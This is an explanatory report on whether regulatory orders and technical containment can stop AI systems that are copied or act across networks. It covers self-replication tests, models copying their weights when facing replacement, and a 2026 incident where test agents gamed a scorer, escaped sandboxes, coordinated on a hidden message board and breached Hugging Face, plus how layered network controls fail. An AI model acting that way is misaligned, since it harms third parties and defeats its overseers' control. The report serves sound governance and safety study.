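# Whether containment and command-and-control regulation can constrain AI systems that operate across networked infrastructure

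## What containment and command-and-control regulation require in order to work

In command-and-control regulation, a public authority limits a dangerous activity by giving a named party a binding order, checking whether that party obeys, and punishing it if it does not. Containment has a similar aim but uses technical limits on what a system can reach. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far either method can constrain artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people can copy quickly, run in many data centres, and connect to power grids, hospitals and government offices.

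Suppose a regulator learns that an AI system has been probing an electricity company's control software, and orders the firm that built the system to stop it. Whether the probing ends depends largely on facts that the order does not change, such as who runs the system, which machines it runs on, and whether anyone else has a copy.

The word "system" also covers several things that someone could try to stop. Developers train an AI model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the model does well on large amounts of data. These numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is about 140 gigabytes, according to the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. A household connection can download it in a little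 over an hour. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Compute means the chips and data centres that training and inference need.

An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools, accounts and networks to carry out a task over many steps. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an agent that reads the output of a failed physics simulation, changes the settings and resubmits the job. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, use an engineers' equation, agent = model + harness, where the harness is the instructions, tool permissions, memory and guardrails around the model. One set of weights can drive thousands of agents that behave differently, and a programmer can rebuild a harness in hours. An order to "stop the system" is therefore ambiguous.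 Cancelling an agent's accounts leaves the weights intact, and halting inference on one set of machines does not stop a copy running on another.

### Orders and their alternatives

Command and control usually means that the state regulates through legal rules backed by sanctions, often criminal ones (Black, 2002, *Critical Reflections on Regulation*). American environmental law is the standard example. OpenStax's *12.2 Command-and-Control Regulation* describes how the statutes of the late 1960s and early 1970s typically limited what a company could release from its smokestacks or drainpipes and penalised companies that exceeded the limit. Other laws required particular equipment.

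The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012) divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. The command can specify a result, such as staying within an emissions limit, or a means, such as installing a ventilation system. The regulator also needs to carry out inspections, because it can only punish breaches it identifies.

The target of a rule can differ from what the rule measures. An emissions limit may apply to each smokestack, but the company is responsible for meeting it. This difference also exists for AI, where it matters more because an agent selects its own actions. DeBardeleben points out that human operators who abuse delegated authority risk their careers and know this beforehand. An AI agent has no career to lose. Engineers can restrict it, alter it or end its run, and a court can penalise its owner, but the penalty falls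 on people and organisations, not on the component that chose the action. A legal order can affect an AI system only through someone able to act on it.

States have instruments other than command-and-control regulation. Liability makes a party pay for harm afterwards, without specifying in advance exactly what it must do. An incentive such as an emissions tax charges for each unit of pollution but lets the polluter decide how much to emit. Under self-regulation, the industry or a single firm makes the rules. According to The Regulatory Review, self-regulation differs from command-and-control only in who makes the rules, since a trade body's rules can be as rigid as a ministry's.

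Regulation can also work through design. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) lists four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or build it. A wall prevents snooping by blocking the view, while a law against snooping threatens a penalty after the fact. Online, software can block behaviour in the same way. A site that requires a password keeps strangers out whether or not they know or care about the rule.

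Containment is this kind of architecture applied to an AI system. It includes isolation from networks, restricted permissions and a working means of stopping the system. These measures can work whether or not the system fears a fine, but engineers have to build them properly. Engineers sometimes fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when agents broke out of an internal test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

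Regulators depend on containment more than legal language suggests. When an official orders a shutdown, the firm's engineers usually have to carry it out, using whatever controls they have already built. If they haven't built any, the firm may fail to comply even if it is willing.

### What has to hold for a stop order to work

In a hypothetical case, monitors at the fence of a licensed chemical plant detect a toxic release above the legal limit. An inspector confirms it, the regulator orders the operator to shut the plant, and the release ends by evening. This response depends on several facts about the plant. The licence names a company with directors and assets, so it has something to lose. The plant has a fixed address. The release built up slowly enough for the monitors to detect it before it did the most harm. Closing the valves ends the process because no duplicate of the plant is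 running elsewhere. And the region can do without the plant's output for a few weeks, so the regulator is willing to order the shutdown.

Without the chemistry, these facts become five conditions:

1. Someone to address: a person or organisation that the regulator can identify and compel, and that has the power to stop the system.
2. A known location: the regulator or the addressee knows which machines the system is running on.
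3. Detection in time: somebody notices the trouble while stopping would still prevent most of the harm.
4. A stop that reaches every copy, so that nothing carries on elsewhere after the addressee has obeyed.
5. A tolerable cost of stopping: the people who rely on the system can manage without it for as long as the stop lasts.

The list serves to order the argument. It comes from the plant example, and no statute prescribes it, but parts of it have a precedent. Lessig (2006), in *Code 2.0*, asked what Pennsylvania would need in order to keep children in the state away from online pornography. Officials would have to know whether a user was a child, whether the user was in Pennsylvania, and what the user was looking at. They could learn none of this from the internet of 1995. These three requirements correspond closely to an addressee, a location and detection. Lessig had less reason to ask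 whether a stop would reach every copy of something that can keep acting by itself.

The disruption caused by an order to stop often depends on how narrowly the recipient can comply. In 1995 the Bavarian authorities told CompuServe, an online service, to remove pornography from its servers or see its executives punished. In Lessig's account, CompuServe objected that it could only comply by removing the material everywhere in the world. It then built a filter that worked country by country, which meant it had to start working out who its users were and where. DeBardeleben reports a similar case from 2026. The US government barred foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. Both firms were able to obey, but at first only by restricting customers whom the orders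 did not concern.

### The argument against conventional levers

The case against relying on orders and containment runs roughly like this:

- An order to stop a system works only if the five conditions hold.
- Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them cheaply and run them on hardware that the developer does not control. Agents, meanwhile, can act through networks on machines in many places and under many owners.
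- For systems like these, at least one of the conditions fails.
- Therefore containment and command-and-control regulation cannot constrain them.

The weak form of this argument is that orders and containment work only while certain facts hold, chiefly who has the weights, where inference runs and who depends on the results, and that those facts can change.

The strong form has serious support for one class of system. Hu and Rong observe that every major framework for governing AI presupposes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator. They describe decentralised systems that have no such party (an "accountability gap") or whose known party can no longer alter them (an "incapacitation gap"). But the strong form claims more than that, and its premise about copying and reach conflates systems whose effects spread widely with systems whose models have been copied beyond the developer's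 control. If an agent works its way into a hundred companies' networks while its model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can halt inference. The model will then direct nothing further, though damage already done remains and so may any programs the agent left running. A model that a thief has copied to unknown machines is much harder to contain, even while it is inactive.

The strong form also treats present arrangements as permanent. People commonly made the same claim about the internet in the 1990s, saying that its nature made it impossible to regulate. Lessig called this "is-ism", the mistake of confusing how a thing is with how it must be. He compared two university networks. At Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, only registered machines could connect, and administrators could trace activity to a particular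 machine. Both networks used the same underlying protocols, but behaviour was easier to regulate at Harvard because of how administrators chose to set up access. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, noted that similar changes, such as systems for certifying facts about users, were emerging without any government mandate.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI is ungovernable by nature, but what worked for the internet only partly applies to AI. Engineers could add identification to the internet later because users had to keep coming back through the network, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights and owns a suitable computer can run the model without going back to anyone. The weak form therefore also has a problem, because some of the facts on which orders depend cannot be reversed once they change.

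Black warns that critics of command and control often attack a straw man in which the state is the sole commander, causes and effects are simple, and policy passes directly from ministry to factory. Real regulation falls short of that everywhere. Officials choose crude instruments, know too little, enforce badly, or come to serve the firms they oversee, and firms are slow to comply. These failings are not enough to reject command and control for AI, because they would also rule out regulating chemical plants. Its results for AI should be compared with its usual results in other fields, where it often succeeds only partly.

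### Why AI might be easier to regulate than most software

Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of scarce, specialised chips in big data centres, and few firms can pay for them. Hu and Rong describe how this could let a government regulate AI through the hardware, although they think events are undermining the argument. On this view, the expense of training confines it to identifiable corporate clusters at companies such as Google and Meta. As long as inference also happens in identifiable facilities, a regulator would know from the start whom to regulate and where, as it does with a chemical plant.

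Their doubts concern both training and inference. Groups have already trained models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on machines scattered across the internet, with no single company owning the hardware. A compressed model of 27 billion parameters can run on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, where no cloud provider sees it. Arbel and colleagues similarly contrast training a large language model, which takes a heavy investment in compute, with running one, which a consumer machine can do without leaving a signature.

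These examples weaken the opposing case less than they seem to. The model running on a Mac Mini is a small one that somebody chose to publish. Hu and Rong themselves place Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is available only to selected partners, at the closed end of their scale. A regulator concerned mainly with the most capable systems still has only a few firms to oversee. Hardware controls look strong against the training of new frontier models but weak against a person running a modest model that is already in circulation.

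### Regulating AI as a technology

If the conditions hold best before release, regulators should give their orders then. Arbel and colleagues come to much the same conclusion, arguing that legislators should regulate AI as a technology, from design and training onwards, as well as its particular applications. They reject the position that an IBM representative put to the US Congress in 2023, which was to regulate uses such as credit decisions and the screening of job applicants, but not the underlying technology.

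They argue that some risks come with the technology wherever it runs, that a separate law for every harm would be slow and leave gaps, and that new harms will appear that no legislator foresaw. Their most relevant point for stop orders is that developers cannot guarantee how others will use a general-purpose model, and that containing it after release is difficult because people can pass it on cheaply and running it leaves little trace. They describe an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help a user obtain the 1918 influenza virus. After the researchers spent roughly $200 on further training, the altered model answered the question. An order to Meta to strengthen its safeguards would not have affected that copy.

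They propose prior approval, under which a firm would need a licence before developing a new system or applying one in a new context. Regulators would examine the system's architecture, objectives, training runs, testing and deployment. They think enforcement after the event is too weak to stand alone, because courts lack resources, harms are hard to trace to a wrongdoer, and penalties may be too small to deter. They compare AI with nuclear reactors and research on deadly viruses, which are useful but not open to everyone. The proposal is based on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody can put probabilities on a possible catastrophe.

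Prior approval delays harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Arbel and colleagues reply that a licensing regime is not a ban and could allow uses with high value and low risk. The regulator would have to identify those uses in advance, which would be difficult if, as they also observe, new capabilities surprise even the developers.

Licensing also depends on people applying for licences. Model weights can be copied easily, unlike a nuclear reactor, and a person who retrains downloaded weights at home has no practical reason to apply. Arbel and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest restricting the publication of weights. Prior approval is most effective while the developer still controls every copy, and how long that control lasts depends on how developers store, host and distribute their models.

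## How AI systems are copied, hosted and run in many places

Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running the finished model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), while running the model takes a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep open the option of restraining AI development. His figures are rough orders of magnitude rather than counts for a particular model, but a tenfold error in either would not close the gap.

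AI companies commonly buy servers that hold eight GPUs. If one such server can run a model, a 10,000-GPU cluster that trained the model could then run 1,250 separate copies of it without any new hardware, and a 100,000-GPU cluster could run 12,500.

Training needs far more hardware than inference because it passes trillions of words through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch, so the chips must repeat the calculation many times and constantly exchange results. Inference leaves the weights unchanged and needs one pass through the model for each word or piece of a word it produces. AI companies also fill data centres with servers for inference, because a single server cannot answer millions of customers. But someone who has obtained the weights may have no customers to serve, and can get answers of the same quality as the developer's from one server.

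The file is large but easy to move. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte (TB, a thousand gigabytes). Network speeds are given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so 1 TB is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), an ordinary speed in a data centre, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. At 1 Gbit/s, which many offices and some homes have, it takes about 2.2 hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower because other traffic shares the line.

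For the model to run quickly, its weights also have to fit in the GPUs' own memory. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, have 640 gigabytes in total, which is too little for a 1 TB model. Eight of the later H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, have about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for the model and a little working data. Engineers can store each weight with fewer digits, at some loss of quality, and halving the file this way would let it fit on the eight H100s.

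Developers seldom publish the size of their closed models, and some may be much bigger. If a model had 5 TB of weights, a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection would need a little over an hour to copy them and five H200 servers, with forty GPUs in total, to run them. The theft would be easier to notice and the model more expensive to exploit, but forty GPUs are still a tiny fraction of what the developer used for training.

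### Why nobody can yet prove that a model is gone

A regulator might order a developer to delete a dangerous model. The developer would first have to find every copy, and it routinely makes many. Barnett points out that developers train frontier models by running many instances of the weights on different hardware and saving numerous checkpoints. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights that lets engineers resume training after a crash. Serving customers creates more copies, because each group of machines that answers requests has the weights loaded in memory. The company may also keep backups, regional copies and variants adjusted for particular uses.

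A careful company could probably delete all the copies of a model's weights that it knows about, but convincing an outsider that no copies remain is much harder. An inspector can confirm that a given disk is empty, but would also have to rule out copies on every other disk. Nuclear inspectors can measure material and look for a shortfall, but copying weights leaves the original intact, so there is no shortfall to find.

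Barnett thinks tamper-proof logs of the training process would not be enough, because someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, meaning physical signals such as a chip's power use that reveal the data inside it. The developer could do this more easily than any outside attacker because it has the hardware in its own building. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks a developer that creates a catastrophically dangerous model should at least have its inference monitored, though even that could start too late if a copy has already left.

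How much proof of deletion matters depends on the purpose of the order. If a regulator only wants a firm to withdraw a faulty product, it can check that the service is off and threaten to prosecute executives who lie, as it would with a withdrawn medicine. A forgotten backup does little harm in that case. Proof becomes essential when one hidden copy could cause a disaster, or when it must convince a rival government that has no reason to trust the company or the regulator. Barnett is mainly concerned with those cases.

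### Who holds the weights

Whether the five conditions for a stop order hold depends heavily on who has the weights and whose machines run them. There are four main cases. In the developer-hosted case, the weights run only on machines the developer controls, whether owned or rented. In the partner-hosted case, identified third parties such as cloud providers or governments run the model by agreement. A model is freely held once people outside the developer's control have copies, through open release or theft. A self-sustaining system obtains its own computing resources and keeps running without a human operator.

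| Hosting situation | Someone to address | Known location | Detection in time | A stop that reaches every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | The developer | Yes | Possible, if the developer monitors use | Yes, unless a copy has already leaked |
| Partner-hosted | Several parties, perhaps in several countries | Each partner knows its own machines | Weaker, because the developer may not see how a partner uses the model | Only if every partner acts |
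| Freely held | Each holder separately, if the authorities can find them | Mostly unknown | Poor until harm appears | No |
| Self-sustaining | No operator, only the owners of the machines it occupies | Unknown and liable to change | Poor, and the system may conceal itself | No |

The fifth condition, that the consequences of stopping a system are tolerable, depends more on who relies on the system than on where it runs. If a hospital network cannot work without a developer-hosted model, stopping that model would have serious consequences, even if the developer could do it easily. Self-sustaining systems are an exception, because stopping one may mean switching off machines that belong to other people and do other work.

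Partner hosting does not completely remove any of the conditions, but regulators have to address several parties instead of one. The contract between the developer and the partner determines whether the developer can shut off the partner's copy itself or has to ask the partner to do it. A government that runs a model on a closed network may give the developer no information about how it uses the model.

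Theft and open release both produce freely held models, but a stolen model may be easier to contain. Barnett notes that if only a limited group has the weights, the authorities might still be able to stop further spread, although they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. A thief also has some reason not to share a valuable model. The authorities have no comparable chance to stop the spread once thousands of people have downloaded a public file. A developer can end a partnership and bring a model back onto its own machines, provided it trusts the partner to delete its copy, but nobody can recall a freely held model.

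### Agents at a distance and copied models

An agent can act on many networks without its weights being moved. Its harness sends the model a description of the situation, and the model returns text that specifies the next action. The harness carries out the action, perhaps on a machine in another country, then sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats. Because every step needs inference, halting inference stops the agent wherever it is acting. Scripts it left behind may keep running, but they cannot revise a plan when a defender changes a password.

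A copied model has its own supply of inference, so halting the original makes no difference to it.

A model normally cannot copy itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that it receives and returns text and cannot read its own weights. An agent with access to the file system that holds those weights could copy the file and start a new instance. A closed model's weights are in the developer's storage, so an agent running in a customer's network cannot copy them without also breaking into the developer's network. An open-weight model's weights are on a public site, where the agent can download them as anyone else can. Guarding the weights is therefore a strong barrier to copying, but only for closed models.

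In 2024 researchers demonstrated a piece of text that spread from one AI-powered application to the next because each application treated it as an instruction. No model weights were copied, and each application's operator could still filter the text or switch the application off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the Berkeley group Palisade Research, classes this as a different threat from models that copy themselves.

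Harnesses can spread too. If a hundred copies on a hundred machines all call one developer's model, that developer can stop them all at once. But if the harness can switch to another supplier's model, or to an open-weight model on a local machine, it can keep running after the developer cuts it off. An investigator therefore needs to know both where the weights are and which other models the harness can use.

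### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have asked since at least 2023 whether a developer-hosted or freely held AI system could become self-sustaining. That year, Kinniment and colleagues described "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire computing resources, copy weights to new servers and adapt to obstacles such as attempts at shutdown. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the idea into its rogue replication threat model, in which agents operate with no human in control, gather resources and evade shutdown. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a scale potentially equivalent to millions of people, and thought that hidden clusters of machines would be hard to shut down. METR's staff disagreed about how likely any of this was.

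METR's analysis was a scenario, and it came before most of the relevant tests. The longest public series of results is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. The institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. On the 11 evaluations the institute tracked over time, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

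That is fast progress, but 60% is an average over separate, simplified tasks. To replicate in the real world, a system has to complete several stages in sequence without being caught. Four independent stages, each with a 60% chance of success, would all succeed about 13% of the time. Actual results varied by stage, with the top models doing best at obtaining compute and money but struggling to replicate onto the compute and keep access to it. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and warned that good results on RepliBench do not guarantee the same performance there.

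A low success rate is also less reassuring if the system can keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, give about a 75% chance of at least one success. But failed attempts tend to alert somebody, so a real attacker might not get ten.

In May 2026, Palisade Research instructed AI models to copy themselves onto another computer in a controlled network, and some succeeded. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes this as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, and reports the researchers' point that shutting down one infected computer is not enough if working copies exist elsewhere. Success rates rose sharply over the preceding year and passed 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus models in some scenarios, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'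 study finds*. The researchers consider that trend more important than the present limits.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* reported experiments at Anthropic on whether a model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though this extrapolation could easily be wrong by some months.

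They add that such a system would have no central point that anyone could shut off, but might spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Even at an assumed three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two, if it found enough vulnerable devices and nobody intervened. To shrink the population, defenders would have to remove more than half the copies in every doubling period. Doubling over days would give them far more time to respond than some conventional malware does, so early detection would be very valuable.

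All these tests measure whether a system could replicate if it tried. Palisade's paper distinguishes this capability from propensity, meaning whether a system would try. The evidence on propensity looks contradictory. The AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which tested 21 agents in realistic working environments without relying on direct instructions to replicate, found the risk widespread but highly dependent on context. According to Palisade's paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure.

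Much of the disagreement probably comes from different views of what counts as an attempt. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must keep an AI service running as demand changes. Starting more copies is a normal way to do that. It becomes a concern when the agent ignores a quota or, in a newer version of the test, when it makes copies because an automated process keeps shutting services down. An order to the operator can also still reach copies made on the operator's own cluster. Meinke and colleagues (2024), whose work Palisade's paper also cites, reported behaviour closer to escape. Frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to external servers after learning that they would be replaced. The researchers set up that situation deliberately, so the result shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often it would.

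### What stands in the way of a runaway copy

Sceptics have a good case against the more alarming readings of these results. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade had planted vulnerabilities for the models to find, and O'Reilly thought a company with even moderate monitoring would be a much harder target. Malware has copied itself between machines for decades, as he also observed, and the new element is that a language model did it.

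His other objection is that the models are large. Sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. It would fill a 1 Gbit/s connection for about 13 minutes, and a 1 TB model would take ten times as long. This argument is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for a firm that runs AI models, because its engineers move files of that size whenever they load a model onto a new server.

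Hosting also costs money. Renting an eight-GPU server costs about $17,500 a month, assuming a price of $3 per GPU per hour. A criminal group with a stolen model could pay that. A self-sustaining system would have to earn or steal the money every month, and payments leave records with banks and cloud providers, or on decentralised computing markets, where strangers rent out spare machines. Hijacked hardware is free until the owner notices that it has slowed down. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that money may be less of an obstacle than sceptics assume, because the models did comparatively well on tasks that involved obtaining it.

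Maintenance looks like the larger problem. Machines restart, owners install updates, and cloud providers close suspicious accounts, so a system has to keep re-establishing itself to last. Persistence was among the weakest areas in the institute's tests. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that counts replication only if it persists and works across different computing environments, also found significant obstacles, including models losing track of earlier context. Both sets of results are about a year old, and newer models may do better. Concealment also looks difficult. In a 2026 study of agents, described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR researchers did not believe that any of the models could hide evidence of going rogue on a larger scale, though they warned that this could change without stronger security and monitoring.

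These objections apply mostly to large models on well-run networks. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a 9-gigabyte file, which takes 72 seconds to send over a 1 Gbit/s connection, and nobody monitors the traffic of a television box. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model of that size got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware without help, which suggests that such a system could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices as it spread. But a model small enough to run on a television box is far less capable than the leading models, and Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems could spread widely while remaining nowhere near capable of large-scale harm.

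The AI systems that would be hardest to shut down are currently among the least capable, while the most capable need servers that cost money and attract attention. This favours regulators, but it may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. These estimates do not directly show how small a dangerous model could become, but reductions in training compute have tended to come with smaller models.

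## Containing agents inside the developer's own systems

The most capable AI models run mostly on machines that their developers own or rent, and containment should be easiest there. The developer knows where the weights are, writes the harness and can cut the power. But developers use their models in riskier ways than customers can. They train agents for long periods with tools attached, and they run some tests with safety filters switched off, because they cannot measure a model's ability to attack computers if the model refuses to try.

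### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can develop a working attack on flawed software. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it had no plans to release. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the internet or to OpenAI's own infrastructure. But agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI said the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also got into four other services.

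OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining what the agents had done. They then published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

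The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for the test's solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring program worked. Greenblatt adds that within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. On both accounts the agents were pursuing a high score and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so an agent can break containment without having escape as a goal.

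OpenAI's report gives enough dates to reconstruct how long the response took.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
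| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A further alert starts the investigation that uncovers the incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family and locked its weights |
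| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to act came eleven days later, six days after the break-in had ended. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack itself without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies realized they were investigating the same incident only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

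OpenAI had also received earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff who investigated the June alert correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or how much it mattered, when they dealt with the July alert. OpenAI had most of the information it needed but had not passed it to the people who could have stopped the tests.

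### A standard for containment

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover five stages, with two each for preparing, detecting and responding, one for recovering, and three for reporting. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI could not have followed the guidance in July, but it is a useful list to compare with the controls OpenAI had then.

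The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to change the term in their official documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI agent" in the guidance is therefore an ordinary AI agent, and the term does not imply that it is more intelligent than people.

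The central concept in the guidance is the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. These actions compromise the limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, distinguishes control incidents, which the AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system.

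The agencies' definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. They treat an action as instructed even if the agent is obeying a command that an attacker hid in a web page, which security engineers call prompt injection. The same goes for a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves a large class of harmful agent behaviour outside the definition.

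The exclusion has some logic, because an attacker caused the hijacked agent's behaviour, and retraining the model to respect its limits may not be the right remedy. It also makes little difference to the design of a sandbox, since a blocked connection stays blocked whoever prompted the agent to try it. The exclusion is harder to defend for detection and reporting. Responders who see an agent copying private files may not know for days whether someone hijacked it, and the victim has lost the files either way. The line is also hard to draw. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the things that led its models away from their tasks in the July incident, and the definition leaves it unclear whether a message from another misbehaving agent counts as an instruction from an "adversarial source".

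### Limiting what an agent can reach

The guidance starts with minimum permissions, which give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires. This limits the harm one agent can do before anybody notices. It gives less protection when the task requires powerful tools, as a hacking test does, or when agents share what they find. On 10 July an OpenAI agent came across credentials for 14 Hugging Face users and posted them to the message board, where agents in later tests could use them. After that, restricting a single agent's permissions did little good, because it could use what the others had obtained.

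Tight permissions can also cause trouble if nobody checks that the task is still possible. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to break through to the internet. OpenAI lists impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long tasks among the causes of the July incident. An engineer who removes a permission therefore also has to remove the tasks that need it, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

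With single-use machines, the operator creates a fresh machine for each run and destroys it afterwards, along with any hidden program or account that the agent set up on it. OpenAI already gave each run its own isolated environment, but that didn't help with anything the agents stored elsewhere. They kept files in an account on another company's service, and their message board outlasted the individual runs. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

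For this reason the agencies ask operators to map every place where an agent could leave something that survives the run. They single out copying model weights and running unmonitored inference. An agent that managed either could keep operating after the developer had stopped the original run.

The main control on network access is a list of allowed destinations. Everything else is blocked, and all permitted traffic passes through a monitored gateway. A short list limits where an agent can send data and reduces the traffic that monitors have to check. The control fails if someone configures the list wrongly or staff keep adding exceptions. Even a list with one entry can fail if the allowed service has a flaw that lets an agent use it to reach somewhere else. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", a more pessimistic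 assumption than the one behind most office networks.

OpenAI has responded by putting high-risk work behind two separate network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a single failure should not open a route out. The second layer helps much less if agents can communicate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in a given layer. With one layer, the chance that at least one agent gets through is about 70%. With two independent layers and no communication, a single agent would have to find both gaps, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. If agents share their discoveries, one can find the first gap and another the second, and the chance rises to about 49%.

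These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be harder to specify, but the calculation shows why an improvised message board was such a serious breach even before any agent reached the internet. Developers often rely on having several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, which assumes that the agents attacking them work separately.

Safeguards in the harness can also make an agent less likely to probe the barriers. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. This suggests that the danger is greatest in private tests, where developers remove those safeguards on purpose. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent that finds a way out can tell the others.

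### Monitoring, stopping and restarting

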